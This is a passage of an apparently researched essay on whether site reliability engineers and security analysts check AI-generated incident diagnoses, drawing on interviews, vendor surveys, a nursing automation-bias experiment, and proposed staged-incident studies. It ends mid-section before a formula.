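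In each interview, the researchers showed participants a selection of the briefs ARGUS had written about the planted faults. They asked how useful and clear the briefs were and how they would affect the time needed to reach a first hypothesis. They transcribed the recordings and grouped the answers into themes. No participant was dealing with an outage during the interview, though some recalled using ARGUS in real incidents.

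All six relied on the diagnoses more than on the fixes, and none claimed to trust the agent unconditionally. Senja and colleagues add that engineers verify each command before running it. One reason may be that a bad command is easier to spot than a bad diagnosis. An engineer who knows that the team's image comes from Docker Hub can see that a query to Amazon's registry is wrong. A wrong diagnosis of an unfamiliar service may not contradict anything the engineer knows.

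Checking a fix can also test the diagnosis. Suppose the brief wrongly attributes an incident to a missing image tag and suggests changing the tag. An engineer who looks up the available tags first will see that the original exists and have to drop the diagnosis. But if the brief suggests a restart, the engineer can confirm that the command is correct and safe without learning anything about the cause. Scepticism about fixes therefore gives some protection against wrong diagnoses, but the amount depends on the fix.

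Every brief named the right fault, so the interviews can't show whether these engineers would catch a wrong diagnosis. The researchers' scoring of the briefs gives a small clue. Two raters independently judged all ten for correctness, evidence and usable fixes. A practising on-call engineer from the company settled their disagreements and also lowered at least four scores where both raters had given full marks. One brief included a step to inspect the connection to Vault, a system that stores passwords and keys, although nothing in the retrieved evidence involved Vault. Another named the failing part of the application but omitted the reference to separate configuration data in that part's specification.

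The raters had a scoring guide and no outage to deal with, yet they let through flaws that someone with experience running the systems noticed. This is one person's judgement about a handful of scores, but it suggests that careful reading may not catch such flaws when the reader lacks operational knowledge.

The participants were also assessing their own organisation's tool, which may have made them kinder to it. But they criticised its fixes, the length of its briefs and its confidence labels, so politeness can't explain everything they said. They may also have overstated how much they verify in order to appear careful, and that is harder to rule out.

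### Two shortcuts

Two of the engineers described what ARGUS had changed in their behaviour, and both changes involved doing less before making a decision.

One engineer skipped a habitual check of Kubernetes after a brief named a missing image, and went straight to the console for the company's Amazon account. The engineer accepted part of the diagnosis without confirming it, but the next step would probably have exposed a mistake, because finding the image in the registry would show that the brief was wrong. The engineer had also moved on to a system that ARGUS couldn't access. If agents lead people to spend their checking time on such systems, skipping a routine check may be worthwhile.

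The other engineer could assess an alert outside working hours and decide whether to escalate it without opening a laptop. This disrupts personal time less, as Senja and colleagues note, but it also makes verification difficult because the engineer relies mostly on the brief. If the brief made a serious fault look minor, the engineer might go back to sleep, and nothing would prompt a second look until another alarm fired or users complained.

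That risk is easy to overlook when discussing whether engineers check before they act, because a decision to do nothing involves no command to inspect or approval to give. The engineers' scepticism about fixes would not help here, since a brief that recommends waiting contains no risky fix.

### How an incomplete diagnosis can look complete

Engineers mentioned failures of ARGUS in four of the six interviews, and all of these failures came from limits on what it could access. In the clearest case, a Kubernetes job failed because a clean-up rule had deleted an image, and the rule was in an Amazon account that ARGUS was not connected to.

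ARGUS records some gaps in its evidence. When a query fails because of missing permissions or credentials, the failure appears in the section of the brief that lists what the agent consulted. During the tests, Kubernetes denied the agent's request for information about a node, one of the machines in the cluster, and an engineer who opened that section could see the denial. But the section covers only systems connected to the agent. ARGUS had no connection to Amazon, so it made no query there and had no failure to list.

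An engineer could therefore have opened every piece of cited evidence for the deleted image and found nothing wrong. The failed download was real, came from the right job and time, and supported the claim. The list of failed queries would not have helped either. The engineer would have found the gap only by asking why an image that used to exist was now missing, and then looking somewhere the brief did not mention.

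This kind of error is hard to count because an engineer who restores the image will see the job run again, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. If the company later asked whether the diagnosis was right, the engineer could honestly say yes. People would notice the mistake only if someone investigated further or the rule deleted another image. Senja and colleagues suggest that an agent should flag what it couldn't observe. That would help with systems the agent knows about, but a fixed list of connections can't reveal a dependency that nobody thought to include.

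### What surveys of SREs have asked

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but the large ones mostly cover the value of AI rather than whether engineers check its output. The most useful is Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey*, which collected 1,363 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Grafana sells observability software, which is used to work out a system's state from its telemetry. It recruited respondents through its own website, newsletters, social media and events, and at other companies' conferences. They include SREs, developers, platform engineers and managers, and many probably already know Grafana's products.

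In Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), 91% of respondents said it would be at least somewhat valuable for AI in their observability platform to assist with root cause analysis. For AI that takes autonomous actions, such as fixing a fault automatically, 77% said the same, but only 49% said it would be "very valuable" or "critical".

The same question gives a rough measure of distrust. Only 4% to 5% of respondents were sceptical about using AI for root cause analysis and the other assisting tasks, but 15% were sceptical about autonomous action. At companies with 100 or fewer employees, 35% were either sceptical of autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000.

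These results fit the ARGUS interviews in one respect, since people are more comfortable with an agent that explains a fault than with one that acts on it. But the results don't show that 91% trust AI diagnoses. The question was how valuable AI would be if it could do the job, and an engineer can want accurate help with root causes while doubting every diagnosis the current tool produces. Marc Chipouras, a Grafana vice president, blurs this difference in *Explainability Is the New Battleground in AI-Powered Observability* by writing that 77% of respondents "support" autonomous action, when they said only that it would be valuable.

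Grafana also asked, "How important is it to you that AI tools explain their reasoning", giving sources, query logic and confidence levels as examples, and 95% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important. Grafana Labs takes this as a sign that practitioners want to keep oversight of what AI does. That is a fair reading, but the answers are weak evidence of whether practitioners check the reasoning, because someone can insist on links to the evidence and open them only occasionally.

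Dynatrace, another observability company, surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises in November and December 2025. According to its report, *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a human currently verifies 69% of the decisions that AI agents make. Elsewhere, the report gives this result as more than two thirds of respondents rather than of decisions, and it counts data quality checks and reviews of drift among the ways people validate AI. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of the agents' output among the validation measures their organisations used.

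Even on the more favourable reading, 69% is leaders' estimate of what other people do. It covers AI agents in customer service, finance and other departments as well as IT operations. It is also unclear what leaders meant by "verified", which could be anything from running a fresh query to clicking an approval button.

Leaders may also describe AI use differently from engineers. For *New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk* (2026), NeuBird AI surveyed 1,039 people who work in SRE, software delivery and IT operations. In the survey, 74% of executives said their organisations were actively using AI to deal with missed alerts and similar problems, but only 39% of engineers said the same. Some of this gap could exist because the executives and engineers may work for different companies, but it is still large enough that executives' answers are a poor substitute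 for engineers' own.

The same caution applies to a PagerDuty survey, covered by APMdigest, in which 81% of executives trusted AI agents to act for the company during a crisis such as an outage. The question was about autonomous action, and executives are rarely the ones on call. The figure can't be compared directly with Grafana's 15%, because the two companies asked different groups different questions.

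Half of SREs now use AI for automated incident response, according to Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 919 leaders, managers and supervisors at companies with revenues of at least $500 million. Respondents said that AI had reduced the time to resolve incidents by less than they expected. Possible reasons include the time engineers spend checking diagnoses, inaccurate diagnoses and badly connected tools.

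*AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026), a set of slides prepared for the SREcon conference, states that engineers trust AI without verification and that people rubber-stamp its suggestions. Alongside this claim, the slides give the statistic that 97% of AI-related breaches stemmed from a lack of human oversight. That figure is about security breaches. It doesn't measure how often on-call engineers check a diagnosis, and it doesn't cover incidents in which oversight worked.

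### What an override rate can show

Records of behaviour would be better evidence than any of these answers. Software could log whether an engineer opened the cited evidence, how long passed between the brief and the first action, and whether the engineer accepted or overrode the diagnosis. *AI-Assisted Incident Response* (2026), an article on the engineering blog tianpan.co, says that almost no teams record when a responder overrides an AI diagnosis or has to undo a recommended action. The article offers no data for this claim, but if true, it would explain why such figures are hard to find.

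tianpan.co's *AI in the SRE Loop* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates on its own but needs a person's approval before it changes a production system. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents, which have helped mitigate over 35,000 incidents, so engineers must have made many of these approval decisions. The figures don't show how many proposals engineers rejected or how closely they checked the ones they approved.

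An override rate would itself need careful reading. It depends on how often the agent is wrong and on how often engineers notice. If *p* is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong diagnoses that engineers reject, and *f* the share of right diagnoses that they reject, then:

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a company finds that its engineers override 3% of diagnoses, and assume for simplicity that they never reject a correct one, so *f* is zero. The same 3% could come from very different situations, as these invented figures show.

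| Diagnoses that are wrong | Wrong diagnoses that engineers reject | Override rate | Incidents in which engineers accept a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All of them | 3% | 0% |
| 6% | Half | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | One in ten | 3% | 27% |

In the top row, the agent is excellent and the engineers check its diagnoses perfectly, while in the bottom row the agent is poor and the engineers accept nearly every diagnosis without checking. A manager couldn't distinguish the two teams by override rate alone.

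Overrides may be unrelated to accuracy. An agent could be wrong 10% of the time while engineers reject 3% of its diagnoses at random, perhaps because they dislike the wording. The override rate would again be 3%, but the engineers would catch only three of the 100 wrong diagnoses in every thousand incidents.

The override rate puts an upper limit on how many errors engineers could have caught by rejecting a diagnosis. If they override 3% of diagnoses and a later review finds that the agent was wrong in 10% of incidents, they caught at most three in ten of its mistakes this way. The rate becomes informative once someone has independently checked the diagnoses that engineers accepted.

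Neither the approval rate for Amazon's coding tool Kiro nor the Kiro team's tally of corrections shows how often someone should have disagreed but didn't.

Other traces are ambiguous too. An engineer who approves a diagnosis within ten seconds may be careless or may have seen the same fault yesterday, and a ten-minute delay may have nothing to do with checking. Opening a link to a log line shows only that the engineer had a chance to read it. The best evidence of checking would probably be the engineer's own queries between receiving the brief and taking the first action, especially any that could have contradicted the diagnosis.

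### Whether approval counts as a check

Many companies count a person's approval as the check, as Google does at its autonomy level L2. It is reasonable to call this verification only if the work the engineer does before approving could have led to a different decision had the diagnosis been wrong.

*How it feels to run an incident with Investigations*, a post by a co-founder of the incident management company incident.io, describes one approval in detail. The co-founder was testing a new feature when a page crashed. The company's diagnostic agent, Investigations, found that the page's code had received a type of item it did not recognise and had looked it up in a table that had no entry for it. The co-founder did not know that part of the product and did not look through logs, dashboards or code. The explanation was enough for the co-founder to judge it "plausible" and continue.

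Claude Code, a coding agent, then compared the diagnosis with the code and with a specification of the data the server sends. It found the mismatch and proposed skipping the unrecognised item so the rest of the page could load. The co-founder agreed to let it submit the change. After the change went live, an engineer asked the co-founder to test the page again.

The co-founder checked only whether the diagnosis was plausible, and would have accepted any diagnosis that made sense to someone who didn't know the code. The coding agent's check was stronger because it used a source that could have contradicted the explanation. But the agent started with all the findings from Investigations already loaded, so it wasn't an independent second opinion. An agent asked to confirm a conclusion may look mainly in the places that conclusion points to.

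The co-founder checked the result by testing the page afterwards. If the diagnosis had been wrong and the page had still crashed, the test would have shown it, but only after a wait for the change to go live. That delay did little harm because the feature was enabled only on demonstration accounts. On a payment service, users would have been affected throughout the delay.

A successful test also doesn't prove that the fix addressed the root cause. Skipping an unrecognised item stops the crash whether the item is new, misspelled or corrupted. Investigations had revealed a pattern across earlier incidents, in which one part of the software introduced a type that another part couldn't handle. The company was looking into it. The fix ended the harm in this case but didn't address the broader pattern, which is acceptable for a mitigation as long as someone follows up.

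Similarly, a reviewer deciding whether to merge a proposed fix can establish that the code is safe, readable and does what its description says without establishing that it addresses the fault. In the replica alert, a change from one valid image tag to another would pass any sensible code review but would not fix a broken health check. Code review is therefore better at catching harmful changes than wrong diagnoses, unless the reviewer also looks at the evidence for the cause.

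Some teams test an AI tool before engineers start to depend on it. In *The One with Denia del Cid*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, the SRE Denia del Cid describes software that labels incident tickets by cause and solution, mostly after engineers have resolved them. When another team has already labelled its tickets by hand, del Cid's team compares the AI's labels with the human ones, then adjusts the AI's instructions and tries again.

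This does verify the tool's work, and it catches systematic mistakes that a tired engineer might miss when seeing diagnoses one at a time. But it can't tell the on-call engineer whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. It also requires good human answers, which some teams don't have. Once a tool is in use, del Cid's team judges parts of it by adoption and user feedback, which show more about whether people like the results than whether they check them.

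### Security analysts

Security analysts who use AI to investigate a possible attack also have to decide whether to check its findings before acting on them. Like on-call engineers, they read alerts and logs under pressure, but an opponent may be trying to hide from them, and a missed attack can go unnoticed for months. Researchers have studied security analysts more closely than they have studied on-call engineers.

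#### What analysts admit

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The researchers recorded whether each statement came from practice or was a prediction, a distinction missing from most surveys of SREs.

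A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a language model's output. They and others blamed human factors such as time pressure, exhaustion and growing familiarity with the tool. Some thought that analysts who share a decision with an AI feel less accountable for it. Almost all interviewees rated over-reliance higher than any other risk, including invented facts and data leaks.

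One manager explained how checking might fade. People use a language model in daily life and it works, then it works at their job too, until "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Thurner and colleagues classify this as a prediction, not a report of what had happened in that team. The explanation is convincing, and it matches Endsley's argument that reliable automation makes people less watchful.

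Other interviewees described human review as normal practice, and one said that experienced colleagues manually cross-check a model's output. The researchers caution that people may have overstated how thoroughly they validate this output. There is some reason for this caution, since the interviewees also named many safeguards that they did not use. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it.

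Analysts' admissions that they skip verification are probably more reliable than assurances that they check, because people have little reason to invent a lapse. The admissions show that some trained analysts skip verification at least sometimes, but not how often. An on-call engineer facing a visible outage may also behave differently from an analyst working through a queue of mostly false alerts.

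Thurner and colleagues also discuss a study by other researchers of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one operations centre sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding information and building context, and seldom asked for high-stakes decisions. People can limit how much they need to check by asking an AI only for help where a mistake would do little harm. On-call engineers have less control over this, because an agent like ARGUS posts a root cause under the alert whether or not anyone asked for one.

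#### What analysts change

The best behavioural evidence comes from Google. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 of the company's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The task was to summarise closed incidents rather than diagnose a live fault. The researchers gave the records of 50 real incidents to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model that is much weaker than those available now.

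In the first experiment, analysts read an incident's record and chose between a summary by the AI and one by a human colleague. They preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons, and pointed out factual problems in the AI's summary in 42%, against 4% for the human one. Some errors were subtle. For example, one summary implied that the company had blocked malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had already run. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the experiment shows that experienced people can find such mistakes when they have the record in front of them.

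In the second experiment, Kramer and colleagues asked analysts to turn an AI draft into a complete and factually correct summary, then compared the texts before and after. The median analyst changed 27% of the draft, but about one draft in four changed by less than 1%. Analysts reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts, and in 33 of these the corrections were more than "a little".

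The light edits don't show whether the analysts checked the drafts carefully. An analyst might leave the text alone because they read every line and found it correct, or because they barely read it. The researchers didn't count the errors left in the finished summaries, so they can't tell which happened. However, two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of their judgements and the originals in 11%.

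Checking took up much of the time that the AI saved. Analysts spent an average of 250 seconds on a summary when they started from an AI draft and 310 seconds when they started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. One analyst said that fixing a draft with invented details took longer than writing a new summary would have. The experiment itself added some of this time, because the analysts first had to read up on incidents they hadn't worked on.

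Google's analysts checked the AI's text because their task was to correct it. The facts they needed were all in one record, and no service was failing while they read. An on-call engineer has to choose to check, may need to consult several systems, and doesn't yet know the true cause. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people can correct AI output under favourable conditions, but weak evidence that on-call engineers will do so during an incident.

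### Test failures at Westermo

Engineers at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, do work closer to incident diagnosis. The company tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, engineers search logs from several devices to work out whether the fault lies in the product, the test software or the test environment. This is much like on-call work, except that no users are waiting, because the failure affects a test and not a live service.

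Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, built AI agents to write reports on industrial test failures. Six practitioners, including developers and people in release management and project coordination, judged four reports on two real failures, first in a survey and then in a group discussion of about 80 minutes. Their ratings of trust in the reports ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

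The participants considered the list of evidence one of the most valuable parts of a report, because it directed them to the relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the proposed cause. They found it useful to start with the root cause in a meeting, but preferred to start with the evidence when investigating a failure in the test software. They also asked for direct links to the logs. Some of the times in the reports were wrong, which could make a cited entry hard to find.

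This is the clearest description in these studies of people using evidence to decide whether to believe a diagnosis. Jansson and colleagues logged the cost, duration and consistency of the agents' work across 120 runs, but they learned how people used the reports only from the survey and the discussion.

The participants also worried that a plausible but wrong report could keep misleading them after they had set it aside. If the agent states that something looks normal, one of them said, "then you might not even think about looking there". An engineer could therefore check a diagnosis, correctly reject it, and still be misled by the rest of the report. In the replica alert, for example, an engineer might find that the image tag exists and discard the brief's conclusion. But if the brief also described the health check as normal, the engineer might leave the real fault until last.

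## Do wrong diagnoses mislead engineers more than right ones help?

On average, AI diagnoses seem to shorten incidents. Google measured a modest gain in a controlled comparison that included cases where the AI was wrong. But even with an average gain, a wrong diagnosis may, in a few incidents, lose engineers far more time than a right one saves. The best evidence for that pattern comes from nurses and nursing students. No published experiment seems to have given site reliability engineers wrong AI diagnoses and measured how much time they lost.

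### What Google measured

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test of Incident Hypothesis, the Google tool that suggests a likely cause once someone declares an incident. The tool reduced mean time to mitigate by 10% compared with incidents in which engineers didn't have it.

This is the right kind of comparison because other improvements at Google should affect both groups equally. However, Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report the number of incidents or a margin of error, and they don't explain how Google assigned incidents to the two groups.

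Google credits a second tool, Investigation Dashboards, with a reduction of roughly 44%. It gathers an incident's relevant metrics, logs and recent changes onto one page and runs automated checks from a library of more than a hundred written by product teams. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper doesn't describe the comparison behind it. Google may have compared these incidents with earlier ones or with unsupported ones. If it used unsupported ones, part of the gap could exist because teams write checks for faults they already understand, which are quicker to fix anyway. The dashboards' anomaly detection also nearly tripled the number of findings, but any anomalies unrelated to the incident are false leads.

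Neither result shows whether engineers checked what they read. The 10% could come from engineers who followed the suggested verification steps, or from engineers who acted on the hypothesis at once. The results also don't separate right hypotheses from wrong ones. Suppose 80% of hypotheses are right, and incidents would otherwise last equally long whether the hypothesis was right or wrong. Two very different invented situations would then both give Google's figure.

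| | Effect of a right hypothesis | Effect of a wrong hypothesis | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 15% shorter | 10% longer | 10% shorter |
| Severe harm | 30% shorter | 70% longer | 10% shorter |

In the second row, a wrong hypothesis costs more than twice what a right one saves, and the company still comes out ahead.

Google could probably find out which row is more accurate. It already asks engineers to confirm which mitigation ended an incident, so it could use their answers to sort the hypotheses into right and wrong. For a fair comparison, the software would also have to generate hypotheses for the other group of incidents and hide them from engineers. Analysts could then compare incidents where engineers saw a wrong hypothesis with incidents where the software hid one.

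### The experiment with nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, did separate good advice from bad in an experiment they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

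Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. They always saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI early-warning tool's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

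| What the AI added | When the AI was most correct | When the AI was most misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| A prediction, with or without annotations | 53% to 67% better | 96% to 120% worse |
| Annotations only | A similar but smaller effect | A similar but smaller effect |

The percentages describe changes in how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies, and a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that, without AI, a nurse's average rating is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, leaving the nurse slightly more worried about the patients who were not emergencies.

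Misleading predictions did the most damage on cases that nurses handled easily on their own. The algorithm struggled with some of these cases, and when its prediction was misleading, nurses got them wrong too. Further analysis suggested that nurses couldn't reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers think the prediction changed how nurses thought about the patient, rather than that nurses were lazy or consciously let the AI decide. If so, telling people to be more careful may not help much.

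#### Explanations without a recommendation

Annotations didn't protect participants from a bad prediction on the same screen. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) likewise reports that explanations did not consistently offset the effect of poor AI.

Without a prediction, the annotations still helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, but both effects were weaker. Whether to hide the conclusion therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Reed, who presented these results to software engineers, was too favourable in telling them that outcomes are better when the AI provides only an explanation. An incident tool could try the same approach by highlighting a recent configuration change and a jump in errors without naming a cause. The engineer would then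 be less likely to follow a bad conclusion but would take longer to reach a good one.

#### More harm per mistake, but fewer mistakes

In this experiment, a single very misleading prediction was about 1.5 to 2.25 times as harmful as a single very good one was helpful.

Over many cases, the answer depends on how often the tool is right. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as misleading as the worst, a tool with a gain of 53% from right predictions and a loss of 120% from wrong ones would break even when 69% of its predictions were right. With a gain of 67% and a loss of 96%, it would break even at 59%. A tool that was right nine times in ten would therefore improve average performance considerably, despite doing serious damage in the tenth case. This calculation is simplified, because most real predictions fall between the extremes. It also treats all changes in the ratings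 as equally important, whereas a hospital would care more about one missed emergency than about several slightly better ratings.

### How far the result carries over to incidents

Other work supports the direction of the effect. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses judged whether wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage caused by moisture. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, while incorrect ones significantly lowered accuracy. The students in Skitka's study also followed most of the wrong directives that their instruments contradicted. Wrong diagnoses probably mislead on-call engineers too.

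The effect may not be the same size for engineers. Nurses in the experiment gave a rating and moved on. They couldn't order another test, and nothing they did affected the patient's condition. An engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis usually finds out, because the errors continue, and can then try something else. In that case, the harm is a delay, which may last five minutes or three hours.

On the other hand, the nurses were misled even with the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas an engineer has to look for it in other tools. The brief also explains its conclusion in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a percentage but gives the engineer more claims to test.

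Experience might help, but the findings conflict. In the wound experiment, people with more work experience were less susceptible to incorrect recommendations. Morey, Rayo and Woods, drawing on their own studies, say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A company shouldn't assume that wrong diagnoses won't mislead its senior engineers.

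How much harm wrong diagnoses do also depends on which incidents the agent gets wrong. In the nurse experiment, the AI failed on cases people found easy, so its wrong predictions led nurses to replace good judgements with bad ones. If a diagnostic agent failed mostly on incidents that would have baffled the engineer anyway, its wrong diagnoses would do less harm, because the engineer would have had no quick answer to abandon. Nobody has published a comparison of the incidents agents get wrong with the ones on-call engineers find hard.

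People tend to leave out these differences when they repeat the result. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports it, by way of a panel discussion and Reed's talk, as a finding about "human users" and "AI diagnostic recommendations". An engineer reading that could easily believe someone had tested incident responders.

### How a wrong diagnosis takes hold

Fixation means staying with one explanation after the evidence counts against it. A fixated person still looks at new data but interprets it to fit that explanation. One of the engineers who discussed ARGUS with Senja and colleagues worried about this. If a brief presents its diagnosis too early and too confidently, the engineer said, "we guide the team into the wrong direction".

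#### A lost cache that looks like heavy traffic

Alex Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer whose job is to keep the AI model Claude running, uses Claude to investigate its own outages. Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* describes a wrong diagnosis that Claude makes repeatedly.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside. Palcuie's graph of such an incident shows the number of requests roughly doubling when errors appear, and both later falling together.

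The lost cache caused the extra load, but Claude concludes from this graph that request volume has gone up and the service needs more servers. Both explanations predict the same two lines, so an engineer can't tell them apart by studying the graph more closely, but could check whether users had sent more prompts. If they hadn't, the extra work must have come from inside the system.

The wrong diagnosis also suggests an action that may partly work. New servers could absorb some of the reprocessing, and the engineer might take a small drop in errors as confirmation and add more servers. Meanwhile, nobody would be investigating what broke the cache or whether part of it could be saved.

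Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says adding a note to its standing instructions fixes this one case, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in the other 99. He wasn't fooled because he has seen this outage many times, but he thinks a new member of the team would be fooled immediately. He trains new on-call engineers, so his prediction is informed, but he doesn't describe an actual newcomer who added servers and lost time. Newer models may also make this mistake less often.

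#### When the AI corrects the engineer

People fixate on a diagnosis even without AI, and an agent can either cause a fixation or break one. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to look into a rise in internal errors. Claude traced them to a bug in the image-processing code. Palcuie says he would have stopped there and left a ticket for the team responsible.

Claude kept investigating and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a batch of around 4,000, all created in the same period with the same style of email address. The other 3,800 had not yet sent any requests. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. On his own, Palcuie would have explained the errors correctly but not noticed that someone was abusing the service.

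In another incident, a colleague who had joined two or three months earlier used Claude to analyse the logs and found the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of them. So the newcomers who are most vulnerable to a wrong diagnosis may also gain the most from a right one. Participants in the ARGUS interviews similarly estimated that a brief saved 20 to 30 minutes on incidents in an unfamiliar messaging system but only two to five on routine Kubernetes alerts, so an engineer who could recognise a mistake in the brief probably didn't need it much.

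#### Searches that end too soon

A diagnosis tells engineers where to look and gives them a reason to stop looking elsewhere. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of its own diagnostic product, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for the root cause of an incident that didn't exist. Codex found refused connections in the checkout service's logs and linked them to a restart of the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier. The errors and the restart had both happened, but neither was still going on.

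An engineer who believed this account might spend the next half hour investigating a healthy product catalogue. If users were complaining about something else, nobody would be investigating that problem in the meantime. The quickest check is to see whether the errors are still occurring, but the account gives the engineer no particular reason to look, because it already explains everything it mentions.

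*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by AI agents and found that agents in failed investigations more often didn't use decisive evidence they had already collected. Even agents that identified the right fault often gave an incomplete account of how it had spread from one service to the next. An engineer who reads only an agent's conclusion won't see the evidence that should have changed it.

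Time pressure probably makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent verification under heavy mental load. Effort also matters outside emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

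None of this research involved on-call engineers. The strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel, according to the same report, and an on-call engineer may feel very accountable. It is reasonable to assume that wrong diagnoses cause some fixation in incident response. But the warning from the ARGUS interview, Palcuie's prediction about newcomers and Reed's use of the nurse experiment are all assumptions about how engineers will behave, not measurements of how often fixation happens or how long it lasts.

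### What Reed's incident stories add

Reed's stories are more relevant because they involve real incidents, but none is about an engineer who accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The most relevant story is about a service whose code an AI translated into Go. The company was running Java and Go versions of the service, and the Go version left some data untagged because it lacked a feature. The responders' diagnosis was apparently correct, but the fix failed because they couldn't judge the new code. The engineer who wrote the service had left, and nobody had thought to ask the AI for tests. They deployed the service two or three times, and the clean-up took days.

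The people in this story therefore had almost no chance of catching an error, and the same could happen with a diagnosis. An engineer who asks an agent about a system because it is unfamiliar will struggle to check the answer, just as a team that asks for Go code because it can't read Go will struggle to check the code. The story can't show how common this is. Responders tend to retell the incidents that went badly rather than the times when AI-translated code worked, and Reed collected these stories from a community interested in such incidents.

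### How a staged incident could measure the harm

Real incidents make poor experiments because no two are the same. In *Incident Groundhog Day*, Silatani (2024) avoided this problem by simulating an outage at a fictitious online shop and having 20 incident managers handle it separately. Since they all faced the same fault, differences between them reflected what they did. Silatani studied how responders differ and didn't test AI advice, but the method would suit such a test.

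Researchers could randomly assign engineers to handle a staged incident with no diagnosis, a right one or a wrong one. They could then measure how much time a right diagnosis saves and a wrong one adds, compared with having no diagnosis. For example, if engineers took 40 minutes without a diagnosis, 25 with a right one and 70 with a wrong one, a right diagnosis would save 15 minutes and a wrong one would add 30. The AI would then have to be right more than two thirds of the time to save engineers time on average.

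To help explain the times, the simulation could also log each engineer's first action, every query that could have contradicted the diagnosis, and when the engineer gave up on it. A long delay before the first contradicting query would suggest fixation, while an early query followed by a slow recovery would suggest that the engineer doubted the diagnosis but had no other explanation to pursue.

The wrong diagnoses would have to be realistic. The lost cache would be a good candidate. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six language models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and classified 16 common reasoning failures in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, which could supply more examples. Partly wrong diagnoses would also be worth including. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) included them in a study of developers debugging AI models. In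 three of the four scenarios, the tool named the right category of fault but the wrong root cause, so the researchers could examine whether a partly wrong diagnosis still leads people to the right repair.

The trust that engineers build over months of good diagnoses is hard to reproduce in a test. If half the diagnoses in a test are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious. In an experiment described by Harvard, recruiters who had a visibly flawed AI stayed vigilant and spent more time on each application, while those with a better one worked faster and delegated more. A fair test would therefore need a long run of right diagnoses before the first wrong one, which would take a lot of engineers' time.

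Twenty participants would also give only a rough estimate if each handled one incident, since each group would have six or seven engineers and engineers vary a great deal. It would help to have everyone handle several different incidents, with the type of diagnosis varied at random. Most of the Ohio State group's studies have involved 20 to 30 people, so 20 isn't unusual. Many companies already rehearse outages in exercises called game days, and could plant a wrong diagnosis in some of them. Engineers might check more in an exercise because they are under less stress than in a real outage, so the results would probably understate how much wrong diagnoses mislead them.

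### When a check is worth the time

If wrong diagnoses can do that much damage, it is tempting to tell engineers to be more sceptical. But scepticism only helps if it falls on the wrong diagnoses. Tajima gives a formula for the errors that a person and an AI make together. Let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right (in the formula for override rates, *p* was the share that are wrong), *q* the chance that the engineer would be right without it, and *R* the share of diagnoses the engineer follows:

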